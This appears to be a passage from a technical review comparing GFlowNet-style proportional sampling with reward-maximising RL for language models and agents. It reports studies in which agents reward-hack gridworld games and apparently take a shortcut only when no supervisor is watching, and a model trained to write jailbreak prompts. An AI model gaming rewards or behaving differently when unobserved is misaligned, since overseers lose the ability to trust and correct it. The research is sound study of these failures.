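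Results also differed widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On AMC 2023, a school competition, the smaller FlowRL model scored 54.5% and GRPO 64.5%. On AIME 2025, the smaller FlowRL model led GRPO by 10.8% to 9.8% when the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem, but trailed by 10.1% to 10.7% when they sampled 64. Most of the overall gain came from MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad, three sets of mathematics and science problems.

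The baselines on those three look weak. The larger model's Minerva score fell from 27.0% to 19.0% after GRPO, and its MATH-500 score fell from 52.5% to 44.4% after REINFORCE++. Training on mathematics shouldn't make a base model worse at it. Part of FlowRL's advantage may therefore reflect problems in the baseline runs, such as with answer format or length, that better tuning would have avoided. Answer lengths also differed on AIME 2025, where FlowRL's answers grew to about 2,000 tokens by step 100 and GRPO's to only about 1,200.

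### Replacing the learned partition function

*GFlowRL* starts from the observation that FlowRL's two networks need very different amounts of training. The language model is already trained and needs only small adjustments, while the network for log Z starts from random values and gets only a few hundred updates. In the FlowRL training logs that Zhu and colleagues published, the gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps. The norms for GRPO and GFlowRL stayed below 6.2.

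The researchers then replaced the learned log Z with random noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.2% accuracy with noise and 35.6% with the learned network. This fits the calculation above, where a change of 1 in log Z is small beside rewards multiplied by 15. But noise lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 48.4% to 44.7%.

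Zhu and colleagues' own tests led them to the opposite conclusion. Removing log Z lowered the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.4% to 9.8%, and replacing it with a constant lowered accuracy to 7.5%. But changing the network from three layers to five lowered accuracy to 10.5%, almost as large a drop as removing log Z caused, and AIME has only 30 problems. Both papers found that a constant did badly. It is unclear why a constant would be so much worse than noise centred on 0.5, since neither gives the model any information about the prompt.

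GFlowRL replaces the network with the group estimate of log Z described earlier and limits how large a residual can be. The limit accounts for most of its lead over FlowRL. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% with the limit and 37.0% without it.

The limit may also remove what was left of distribution matching. The settings list bounds of 0.2 and 0.28. If these are the bounds on the residual, almost every answer in a mixed group exceeds them. With a multiplier of 8 and four correct answers out of eight, each correct answer has a residual of about −4 and each wrong one about +4, which the algorithm cuts to −0.2 and +0.28. Every correct answer then gets the same push, however rare or common it has become. This would explain why the multiplier hardly mattered: accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% for values from 1 to 15. (The paper says that the uneven bounds favour raising probabilities,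 but in its formula a positive residual means too much probability, so they favour lowering them.)

The method worked on two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 billion and 235 billion total parameters, on which FlowRL diverged. These models use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 7B, mathematics | 23.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
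| Dense 32B, mathematics | 22.7% | 38.3% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Mixture of experts 30B, mathematics | 74.5% | 75.8% | diverged | 78.3% |
| Mixture of experts 235B, mathematics | 81.3% | 82.4% | diverged | 83.4% |
| Dense 7B, Codeforces rating | 887 | 1,314 | 1,549 | 1,646 |

A 14-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 2,048, compared with 1,936 for DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with an improved version of GRPO. GFlowRL also trained a model to write prompts that get other models to produce harmful text, a task on which FlowRL again failed to converge. The prompts succeeded 82.5% of the time on one standard test and 79.5% on another, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for the best earlier attack.

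The dense-model comparisons need some caution. The GRPO and FlowRL figures for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models match those Zhu and colleagues published, to within rounding, so they appear to come from the original runs. Those runs sampled 8 answers per prompt during training, while GFlowRL's listed settings are 16 answers per prompt and different sampling settings for the tests. The mixture-of-experts results don't have this problem, but they show much smaller gains over GRPO, of 2.5 points and 1 point.

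### Old answers and well-chosen prompts

Generating answers takes up most of the time in this kind of training, so an algorithm that can learn from old answers has a practical advantage. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues used this advantage in 2025 in Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony. Some machines generate answers while others train on a shared store of them, without waiting for each other. The squared loss still works on answers from an out-of-date policy, so the method's main benefit is speed. Its effect on rare answers depends on which answers the store keeps, as with the replay buffers on the arithmetic task.

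Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use the learned log Z to decide which prompts to train on. Their method, PACED-RL, replaces the reference model in the target with the policy from just before the update:

p(y) ∝ p_old(y) exp(R(y)/0.05).

Taking logarithms and averaging over the old policy's answers gives

accuracy = 0.05 log Z − 0.05 KL(p_old‖p).

The last term stayed below 0.004 in training, so 0.05 log Z is a good estimate of how often the model solves a prompt. PACED-RL selects the prompts whose estimate is closest to 50%, where training is most informative. It also replays correct answers, favouring prompts whose estimates were least accurate.

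The formula also shows that the policy is far from its supposed target. If the model solves a prompt half the time, the target's true partition function would give 0.05 log Z = 0.965. The learned value is close to the accuracy of 0.5 only because each update covers a tiny part of the distance to the target. In effect, the network predicts average reward, as PPO's value network does.

The target also moves with every update. The loss is zero for any policy whose answers all earn the same reward, including one that always writes the same correct solution, so it does not preserve rare correct answers over a long run. A store of 128 answers that takes in 64 new ones at each step helps little, because each answer stays in it for only about two steps.

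Kim and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and FlowRL on models already specialised in mathematics. The table also includes LILO, which generates answers to four times as many prompts and keeps those whose accuracy is closest to 50%.

| Method | Answers generated | Average accuracy, 1.5B | Average accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1× | 29.1% | 37.2% |
| FlowRL | 1× | 27.1% | 36.5% |
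| LILO | 4× | 31.2% | 40.1% |
| PACED-RL | 1× | 32.1% | 40.1% |

In this independent test, FlowRL scored below GRPO at both model sizes. The test differed from the original experiments in its base models, training problems and answer limit, which was 3,072 tokens instead of 8,192. The shorter limit may hurt FlowRL in particular, because its answers grow longer. Still, FlowRL's gain over GRPO disappeared under these changes, so it is not a general property of the method.

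PACED-RL did well for the amount of text it generated. Kim and colleagues report relative gains on AIME of up to 29.1% over GRPO and 40.0% over FlowRL. They attribute these gains to the larger model, but the figures match the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, the larger model's relative gains are about 20% over GRPO and 15% over FlowRL. Since LILO matched PACED-RL's average at 7 billion parameters, much of the benefit probably comes from choosing prompts of the right difficulty.

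### What the diversity scores measure

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the variety of approaches in 16 answers to each AIME problem from 1 to 5. Human raters then scored the same answers from 1 to 3. *GFlowRL* used the same kind of prompt with a different OpenAI model as the judge.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini, 1 to 5 | Human raters, 1 to 3 | Judge for GFlowRL, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
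| REINFORCE++ | 1.11 | 1.10 | – |
| GRPO | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| PPO | 1.31 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| FlowRL | 2.28 | 2.45 | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | – | – | 3.93 |

The differences are large, and the human raters ranked the four methods in the same order as GPT-4o-mini did. The instructions concern solution strategies, so the scores should reflect more than wording, although GPT-4o-mini was also told to look for subtle differences. On GPT-4o-mini's scale, a score of 2 means that 11 to 13 of the 16 answers use the same main approach, so FlowRL's answers were more varied than GRPO's but not very varied.

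The ratings cover attempted approaches, whether or not they lead to a correct answer. FlowRL's accuracy on AIME was between 11% and 24%, depending on the year and the model, so more than three quarters of the answers compared were wrong. A model that fails in many different ways would score well. Longer answers also leave room for more changes of approach. Neither study reports a score for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether FlowRL added variety or only lost less of it.

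Zhu and colleagues cite the spread of rewards during training as further evidence of exploration. FlowRL's spread was higher than GRPO's at three of the five later checkpoints they list and lower at two. With right-or-wrong rewards, the spread depends only on the proportion of correct answers, so it would be the same however many methods produced those answers.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is not lowered by additional wrong answers, so it is a better guide to rare successes. On LiveCodeBench, pass@16 was 49.5% before training, 52.3% after GRPO and 56.3% after FlowRL, so reward maximisation improved coverage, but by less than FlowRL did. On AIME, Kim and colleagues measured pass@k for values of k up to 256. PACED-RL scored higher than GRPO and FlowRL at every k, by up to 14.2% and 9.1% respectively in relative terms. Some of the successes at 256 attempts may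 be luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Pass@k can also rise without any new strategy. If a model's only method for a problem works in 1% of attempts, pass@16 is 15%, and doubling the method's success rate raises pass@16 to 28%. Similarly, some of GFlowRL's lead over DeepCoder may reflect answers cut off by the length limit. Out of 408 Codeforces problems, GFlowRL solved 108 that DeepCoder didn't solve in 16 attempts, and DeepCoder solved only 2 that GFlowRL missed. In at least one of the published examples, DeepCoder never produced a finished program.

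Counting how many of the known solutions a model finds avoids most of these problems. In the only such comparison that includes FlowRL, on the HypoSpace puzzles, FlowRL found fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of three tasks. This result is hard to reconcile with the judges' scores, unless much of the variety they scored was in wrong answers or depended on the kind of problem.

### From the Game of 24 to the Game of 42

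In *Do GFlowNets Transfer?*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether variety learned on one puzzle carries over to a closely related one. In the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The researchers applied GFlowNet training to three Llama models on 20 such puzzles, with a reward of 100 for success and 0.001 for failure. They then tested the models on new puzzles with a target of either 24 or 42, allowing 20 attempts at each. The table shows averages before and after training, taken over the nine combinations of sampling settings they tried. They measured variety on puzzles with at least seven solutions by counting the distinct correct solutions found for each puzzle solved.

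| Model | Solved, 24 | Solved, 42 | Distinct solutions, 24 | Distinct solutions, 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6% → 24% | 13% → 18% | 1.5 → 2.2 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| 3B | 17% → 34% | 19% → 18% | 1.2 → 1.9 | 1.2 → 1.1 |
| 8B | 21% → 35% | 35% → 35% | 1.2 → 1.5 | 1.6 → 1.6 |

(The figure of 1.0 for the smallest model leaves out settings in which it solved nothing.)

Training improved both accuracy and variety on the Game of 24, but almost none of the gain in variety carried over to the Game of 42, and only the smallest model solved more of those puzzles. Even on the Game of 24, the trained models found only about two of the seven or more solutions. Gupta and colleagues didn't train a reward-maximising model for comparison, so the results don't show that GFlowNets transfer worse than GRPO. With only 20 training puzzles, a model trained by any method might have learned patterns specific to 24.

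### Unmatched baselines and missing low rewards

FlowRL includes the reference model in its target, so a fair baseline would include it too. At least in principle, GRPO with a KL penalty of about 0.067 on the same normalised rewards would have the same target as FlowRL before length normalisation. Zhu and colleagues say that their baselines follow the training software's standard recipes, but they don't give the strength of the KL penalty or entropy bonus. *GFlowRL* lists both as zero for GRPO, but these settings can't apply to the baseline runs it reused from the earlier paper. Neither comparison therefore isolates the effect of the GFlowNet loss from that of the reference model, the sampling settings or the handling of long answers.

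The most direct test of distribution matching in these papers doesn't involve language. The GFlowRL researchers trained samplers on a 100-dimensional target with three separate peaks. After 500 steps, GRPO's samples had concentrated on one peak, while GFlowRL's had begun to cover several. FlowRL's samples were still spread almost evenly and didn't follow the peaks, which looks more like unfinished training than a match to the target.

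None of these experiments measures what happens to a low-reward outcome like C. The mathematics problems give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the Game of 24 has no partial credit either. Programming tasks could test this, because a program that passes one test in 20 can earn a reward of 0.05. However, the published programming results count only complete solutions, so they can't show whether training kept the partial ones.

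## Finding rare good behaviour in language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task in many steps, such as opening web pages, calling tools, editing files or moving through a simulated house, and the environment responds to each step. Some behaviour that developers want, such as checking a result before submitting it, may appear only once in thousands of runs. Reward maximisation can quickly make such behaviour common, but under other conditions it removes the behaviour permanently.

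### A behaviour seen once in 10,000 runs

Suppose the reference model has three kinds of behaviour. A rare one has a probability of 0.0001 and earns a reward of 1. A common one has a probability of 0.5 and earns 0.2. All other behaviour has the remaining probability of 0.4999 and earns 0.01. Sampling in proportion to ref(x)R(x), the more practical form for language models, gives them weights of 0.0001, 0.1 and about 0.005. The rare behaviour therefore makes up 0.0001/0.1051, or about 0.1%, of the samples.

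The KL-regularised optimum at β = 0.05 instead multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/β). The factor is about 485 million for the rare behaviour, 55 for the common one and 1.2 for the rest, so the rare behaviour gets 99.9% of the probability. Once a run has found a behaviour that is clearly the best, maximisation amplifies it far more than proportional sampling does.

The comparison changes if the rare behaviour gets a lower reward. The last column of the table leaves out the reference model and treats each of the three kinds of behaviour as a single outcome.

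| Reward of the rare behaviour | Reference times reward | KL-regularised, β = 0.05 | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 0.2, the same as the common one | 0.019% | 0.020% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 0.0048% | 0.00097% | 19% |

In the second row, the first two targets both leave the rare behaviour 5,000 times less likely than the common one. They differ in training, where drift and chance tend to eliminate the rarer of two equally good behaviours, while trajectory balance pushes it back towards its target probability.

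The third row could describe an agent that is still clumsy at a promising approach, or a scorer that undervalues it. Weighting by reference times reward gives the behaviour five times the share that the KL penalty does, but it still appears in only one run in 21,000. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.01), it would appear once in 16 billion runs. The behaviour is common in every row only under the target in the last column, which requires a reliable way to sort runs into kinds of behaviour.

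These shares hold only if training has already reached the behaviour. With groups of 16 runs, one group in 625 contains it, on average. If each kind of behaviour has its own logit and training on the other groups raises the common kind to 99% of runs, the rare kind falls to about one run in 50,000. GFlowNets can't learn from behaviour that hasn't appeared in any run either, but they can keep training on a rare run long after an older version of the policy produced it.

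### Events the agent doesn't control

An agent chooses only its own actions, whereas a model writing an answer chooses every token. The environment supplies the rest of the agent's trajectory, such as search results, dice rolls and other people's replies. A target distribution over whole trajectories covers both, so it can assign chance events probabilities that no policy could produce.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives a minimal counterexample. The agent has only one available action, and a fair coin then determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. Every policy is the same here, with an average reward of 0.5 and no divergence from the reference model. But the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, applied to trajectories, weights heads by exp(1/β) and tails by 1. At β = 1, the target has heads in 73% of runs, and at β = 0.05 in all but two runs in a billion.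 The formula also gives too high a value for the best possible score:

β log[(1 + exp(1/β))/2].

This is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 0.05, although every policy scores 0.5.

The error matters more when the agent has a choice. Suppose it can either gamble or take a steady action that always earns 0.5, which is also the gamble's average reward, and the reference model chooses each half the time. At β = 0.05, the steady action's weight in the trajectory target is e¹⁰, about 22,000. The gamble's weight is the average of e²⁰ and 1, about 243 million, so the agent gambles in 99.99% of runs sampled from the target. Even a gamble that succeeded once in 100 attempts would have 220 times the weight of the steady action.

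Whether training makes this mistake depends on how it fits the target:

| Training method | Share of the gamble |
|---|---|
| Imitating runs, weighted by exp(R/β) | 99.99% |
| Minimising reverse KL | 50% |
| Squared log-ratio loss with target exp(R/β) | 50% |
| Trajectory balance on log R, with a floor of 0.001 | 6% |

Imitation copies lucky runs, so it overvalues a gamble. Reverse KL and the squared loss with an exponential target both use the gamble's average reward, which is the right comparison. Trajectory balance on log R uses the geometric mean of the reward, so it undervalues the gamble.

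Zhang's remedy is to set a target for each token, based on the average return when the agent continues from that token. Random tool outputs then add noise to the updates without changing their average direction. This is a theoretical result, and Zhang lists large-scale experiments as future work.

### Rewards with nothing between success and failure

Many agent tasks have no low-reward mode that training could preserve. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a request, and it gives partial credit for a partial match. *VH-GPO* (2026) uses this score for evaluation but not for training. In training, the reward is 10 for a perfect purchase and 0 for any other result, minus 0.1 for each badly formatted action, so a shirt in the right size but the wrong colour counts the same as no shirt.

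*From History to State* (2026) rewards progress in the same shop. A perfect purchase earns 3, each required option selected earns 0.15, selecting all of them earns another 0.10, and each step subtracts 0.01. When there are two required options, a run that selects both but fails to buy exactly the right product earns 0.40 before step penalties, compared with 3.40 for a success. Such runs form a low-reward mode much like C. But a run that makes no progress ends with a negative total, so a GFlowNet would need a reward floor or an adjusted scale, and either one changes the shares.

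With all-or-nothing rewards, an approach can still earn little on average. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, an approach that succeeds in 5% of runs averages 0.05. When the agent's own choices cause the failures, each successful run is a separate outcome with full reward, and a proportional sampler can learn to produce only those runs. When chance causes the failures, no policy can select the successful runs, so the approach's average reward stays at 0.05.

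Long tasks make good approaches look worse than they are. If a new approach takes 20 steps and the agent gets each step right 70% of the time, the whole run succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. The other runs receive no reward, even though most of their steps are correct. *GFlowRL* adds that run length and reward noise both tend to grow with model size.

### GFlowNet training on games and household tasks

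*GFlowVLM* (Kang, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) tested GFlowNet training directly on agents, using a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. In NumberLine, the agent adds or subtracts 1 until it reaches a target number. In Blackjack, it decides whether to take another card. In ALFWorld, a simulated house, it has to find objects and then clean, heat, cool or move them.

The baseline was RL4VLM, which trains the same kind of model with PPO. The table shows the version whose prompt included past actions, as the GFlowNets' prompts did. The last column counts distinct successful runs among 16 attempts at each ALFWorld task the model solved at least once.

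| Method | NumberLine | NumberLine, unfamiliar numbers | Blackjack | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, unseen scenes | Different successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 90.3% | 4.4% | 41.0% | 22.1% | 6.1% | 1.11 |
| GFlowNet, whole-trajectory loss | 100% | 6.2% | 41.4% | 25.7% | 10.9% | 1.41 |
| GFlowNet, subtrajectory loss | 100% | 7.0% | 41.7% | 26.1% | 12.3% | 1.40 |

The Blackjack gain is too small to mean much. The gain in ALFWorld success rate depends on the longer prompt, which includes past actions. In an ablation in the supplement to *GFlowVLM*, GFlowNets without past actions in the prompt solved 22.1% to 22.9% of tasks, about the same as PPO. They still found 1.34 to 1.37 distinct successful runs per solved task, so the gain in variety is more reliable. It is also modest, since most solved tasks must have had only one distinct successful run among the 16 attempts.

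The agents may not have sampled in proportion to reward. The NumberLine reward is 100 divided by one plus the distance from the target, so stopping one short earns 50 and two short earns 33. If the target is 3 and the possible final numbers are 0 to 5, a proportional sampler would finish on 3 only 34% of the time. The trained agents succeeded in 100% of episodes, so either the tests used each agent's most likely actions instead of samples, or training did not produce proportional sampling.

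When Kang and colleagues trained PPO with the same reward instead of the original one, its success rate on NumberLine fell from 89.4% to 34.8%. One possible reason is that PPO adds up rewards over an episode. If it received this reward at every step, moving back and forth near the target for ten steps would earn over 400, while reaching the target immediately would earn 100.

In Blackjack, a win earned 20, a draw 10 and a loss 10⁻¹⁰. The logarithms of the win and loss rewards differ by 26. For a single decision with no draws, a squared loss on log-rewards would therefore make an action that wins 50% of the time 13.5 times as likely as one that wins 40%, even though its average reward is only 1.25 times as high. A very low minimum reward combined with random cards can thus make a nominally proportional sampler behave much like a maximiser.

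ALFWorld has a low-reward mode because the agent earns 1 for a subgoal and 50 for the complete task. Kang and colleagues report only complete successes, so their results don't show how often the trained agents stopped after a subgoal.

Two further experiments concern how the agent finds good behaviour. In the first, when the agent failed a NumberLine episode, the researchers added a correct run to the training data, which off-policy training allows. Success on unfamiliar numbers rose from 6.2% to 17.3% with the whole-trajectory loss. PPO had no such examples, so a comparison with PPO reflects the value of the demonstrations as well as the training method. In the second, the researchers left out the initial supervised training, and success on ordinary NumberLine with the subtrajectory loss fell from 100% to 23%. The GFlowNet objective could not make up for a model that initially rarely produced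 the right actions or rarely stopped at the right time.

*AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses trajectory balance to choose the design of an agent system. A small network writes a sequence of up to 16 symbols, and a program turns it into a workflow of language-model calls, such as parallel reasoning followed by a check. Training changes the small network and some of the prompts but not the language models. On four benchmarks, the resulting systems averaged 74.3% accuracy, and 72.1% when attackers inserted malicious content. AFlow, the next most accurate method without attacks, fell from 71.5% to 57.3% under attack.

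Yue and colleagues also replaced the GFlowNet with PPO, REINFORCE and a tree search over the same set of possible designs. All three gave lower accuracy and robustness at a similar cost. This comparison is better controlled than most, but it measures how good the designs were, not how many different good designs the sampler kept. A workflow that gives a wrong answer can still earn up to 0.2 for robustness, minus its running costs, so the study could have shown what happens to low-reward outcomes by reporting how often they occurred.

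### Agents that settle on the first rewarding path

The experiments in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) illustrate the problem that proportional sampling would have to solve, although they did not test that method. Çağatan and Zhao converted a set of small grid games, the AI Safety Gridworlds, into text. In some of these games, the observed reward used in training differs from a hidden reward for doing what the designer intended. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO, in groups of only four runs.

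In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained agents instead stepped back and forth over one arrow tile. The observed reward of the agents with 7 and 14 billion parameters levelled off at about 22, while their hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. According to the researchers, training never sampled a policy that completed laps.

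GRPO might not have switched to laps even if it had found them. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that the researchers tested without training, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24. The study gives 50 as the highest possible observed reward, but this estimate comes from the original games, and the study shortened the episodes to 50 steps. Laps and the exploit may therefore be almost equally good on the reward used in training. A proportional sampler that had found both would then give each about half of its runs, if each counted as one outcome.

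In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 40 and 25. On these rounded figures, the gap between observed and hidden reward is 15 points in both cases, although Çağatan and Zhao say that it narrowed with model size.

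They also say that the agents never discovered the safe path. This fits the smaller models, whose hidden reward stayed near zero, better than it fits the largest one. The largest model's observed reward of 40 is about the maximum, and it could hardly have reached that while regularly losing points in front of the supervisor. It had probably learned to take the safe route under supervision and the short one otherwise. If so, it had found the safe behaviour, but the observed reward gave it no reason to take the safe route when the supervisor was absent.

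The researchers tried several remedies. Neither GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps, nor a longer record of past moves changed the results. Prompts that encouraged exploration made the agent try more routes at first, but it still settled on the unsafe shortcut. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 did not prevent the exploits, and a weight of 0.1 produced incoherent text. An entropy bonus on tokens mostly varies the wording or single moves, but to complete a lap the agent must follow a different plan for many steps.

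An on-policy GFlowNet that started from the same models would probably have missed the laps too.

### Exploring strategies instead of actions

In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) try to find rare good behaviour by changing how the agent produces its runs. Before each action, the agent writes a short strategy in plain language. It samples the strategy at a high temperature to get different plans, and the rest of its output at a lower temperature to carry out each plan competently. In some runs, the agent also receives an earlier strategy that failed, with instructions to find its flaws and write a different one. In others, it builds on a strategy that succeeded.

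The learning algorithm is still GRPO, so this is not a test of proportional sampling. The table shows success on new tasks from four environments, with one attempt per task.

| Environment | Before training | GRPO | Strategy-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult programming problems | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone apps | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Rearranging a simulated house | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
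| Tool calls across simulated apps | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The results on the programming problems used for training address discovery more directly. The untrained model solved 69% of these problems at least once in 2,048 attempts per problem. The best competing method ended at 64% success. Strategy-guided training reached 73%, so it must have solved some problems that the untrained model never solved in those attempts.

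However, the 2,048 attempts were independent, whereas strategy-guided runs could draw on earlier failures, including the output of failed programs. Some of the extra solutions may come from this feedback rather than from wider exploration. In ablations on 144 especially hard problems, removing the failed strategies hurt performance more than removing the successful ones. Using the high temperature for every token also gave worse results than using it only for the strategy. High-temperature actions often differ only superficially, such as taps on the same button in slightly different places.

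The method depends on what the original model can already do. A model with 600 million parameters solved almost nothing with or without it, while models with 4 and 8 billion parameters clearly benefited.

Szot and colleagues say their sampling method should work with any online reinforcement-learning algorithm, though they tried only GRPO. Combined with a GFlowNet, it could supply the missing runs and a written strategy for each. A designer could then group the runs by strategy and treat each strategy as an outcome. The target distribution would resemble the last column of the first table, where even a behaviour with a reward of 0.05 gets 19% of the runs.

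### Useful steps in failed runs

A run can contain good behaviour and still receive no reward. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 as an expert to demonstrate WebShop tasks to a smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 succeeded on 36% of the training tasks, and the usual approach is to train on those successes and discard the rest. But they found that many of the failed runs contained skills the smaller model lacked, such as moving to the next page of results or backing out of an unsuitable product.

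To find the useful steps, the researchers restarted the smaller model from five evenly spaced points in each expert run. If the model failed from the beginning but succeeded from the first of these points, the expert's steps before that point must have helped. If it succeeded from one point but failed from the next, the expert had probably made a mistake in between. They then trained the model on successful continuations, including the helpful expert steps, and left out the parts that seemed harmful.

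The table compares this with standard training on successful runs, with the same number of attempts per task for both. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science experiments that take about 20 steps each.

| Environment | Successful runs only | With useful steps from failures |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 11,338 expert runs | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| WebShop, 2,835 expert runs | 41.4% | 46.8% |
| ScienceWorld, 2,120 expert runs | 62.5% | 68.5% |

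Adding runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker and much cheaper model, raised the results on WebShop to 62.0% and 50.0%, but this version also used more attempts per task. Lan and colleagues picked the best model from several rounds of training, so the absolute figures may be somewhat too high.

This was supervised training on selected runs, and it used neither a GFlowNet nor a reward-maximising algorithm. It exposes a weakness that both share when the only feedback is success or failure. A failed run earns zero reward, so a proportional sampler assigns it zero probability, and GRPO lowers the probability of all its steps, good and bad. Partial credit could help only if it rewarded the good steps. Moving to the next page, for instance, doesn't improve the product score unless the agent then finds a better product.

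The method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier point in a run. A simulated shop can do this, but an agent that has sent an email or placed a real order can't take the action back and try again.

### What broad sampling costs

A proportional sampler produces mostly poor behaviour when poor behaviour is common. In the first worked case, its average reward is 0.19, compared with more than 0.999 for the KL-regularised optimum. Agents' runs also take a lot of machine time. If each run takes five minutes, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes about 830 machine-hours to appear, on average. Proportional sampling raises the behaviour's share to 0.095% of runs, but it still takes about 88 machine-hours to appear.

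A sampler that keeps rare good behaviour also keeps rare bad behaviour that earns a reward. To show this, we add a *reward hack*, a way of getting a high score without doing the task, to the worked case. It has a reference probability of 0.01, taken from "everything else", and a reward of 1. The table shows how often each behaviour would appear in 10,000 runs.

| Reward of the rare good behaviour | Target | Reward hacks | Rare good runs |
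|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference times reward | 869 | 9 |
| 1 | KL-regularised, β = 0.05 | 9,901 | 99 |
| 0.5 | Reference times reward | 870 | 4 |
| 0.5 | KL-regularised, β = 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.005 |

If the good behaviour earns as much as the hack, the KL-trained policy and the proportional sampler both produce 100 hacks for every good run. A developer with a check that could recognise the hacks would then find more good runs in the KL-trained policy's output. But if the reward undervalues the good behaviour, the KL-trained policy produces it about once in two million runs, compared with about once in 2,300 for the proportional sampler. Proportional sampling is therefore most useful when the training reward is unreliable and a better check is available later.

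That check could be a test suite, a human reviewer or a slower and more accurate scorer. Developers can then deploy only the runs that pass, or train another policy on them. Without a check, users get the sampler's unfiltered output, including the hacks.

A check is also useful only if the agent can make several attempts before anything irreversible happens. If a good behaviour occurs in 0.095% of attempts and the check is perfect, 1,000 attempts give a 61% chance of at least one success. A programming agent might run that many attempts in a test environment, but an agent that books flights can't make 1,000 real bookings and keep the best one.

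### From broad sampling to a higher exponent

These drawbacks suggest starting with broad sampling and then raising the reward exponent. The next table shows the first worked case with different exponents. Each behaviour's weight is its reference probability times its reward raised to the exponent.

| Reward exponent | Share if the rare behaviour earns 1 | Share if it earns 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095% | 0.0048% |
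| 2 | 0.50% | 0.0012% |
| 4 | 11% | 0.00008% |
| 8 | 99% | 0.0000003% |

If the rare behaviour earns the full reward, a sampler with an exponent of 8 is about as concentrated as the KL-regularised optimum. But the same exponent removes the behaviour almost completely if the agent still performs it badly and earns a reward of 0.05. The exponent should therefore rise only after the agent has had a chance to improve.

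One possible schedule is:

1. Sample with an exponent of about 1, use varied strategies to reach new behaviour, and store every run that earns anything.
2. Check the stored runs with a better scorer, correct undervalued rewards, and remove reward hacks.
3. Replay the remaining rare runs often enough for the agent to become more reliable at them.
4. Raise the exponent in small steps, and stop if a behaviour worth keeping starts to disappear.

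The second step is essential because a higher exponent favours whatever scores highest, including hacks. A higher exponent also does little to separate behaviours with similar scores. With observed rewards of 24 for laps and 22 for the exploit, raising the exponent from 1 to 8 increases the share of laps only from 52% to 67%.

This schedule appears to be untested on language-model agents. Kang and colleagues kept the same reward throughout training, and the gridworld, strategy and expert-failure studies did not use proportional sampling. In the closest experiment, Fawkes and Hartford raised α while training a molecule builder. This changed the loss, not the exponent, and the task had none of the chance events that agents encounter.
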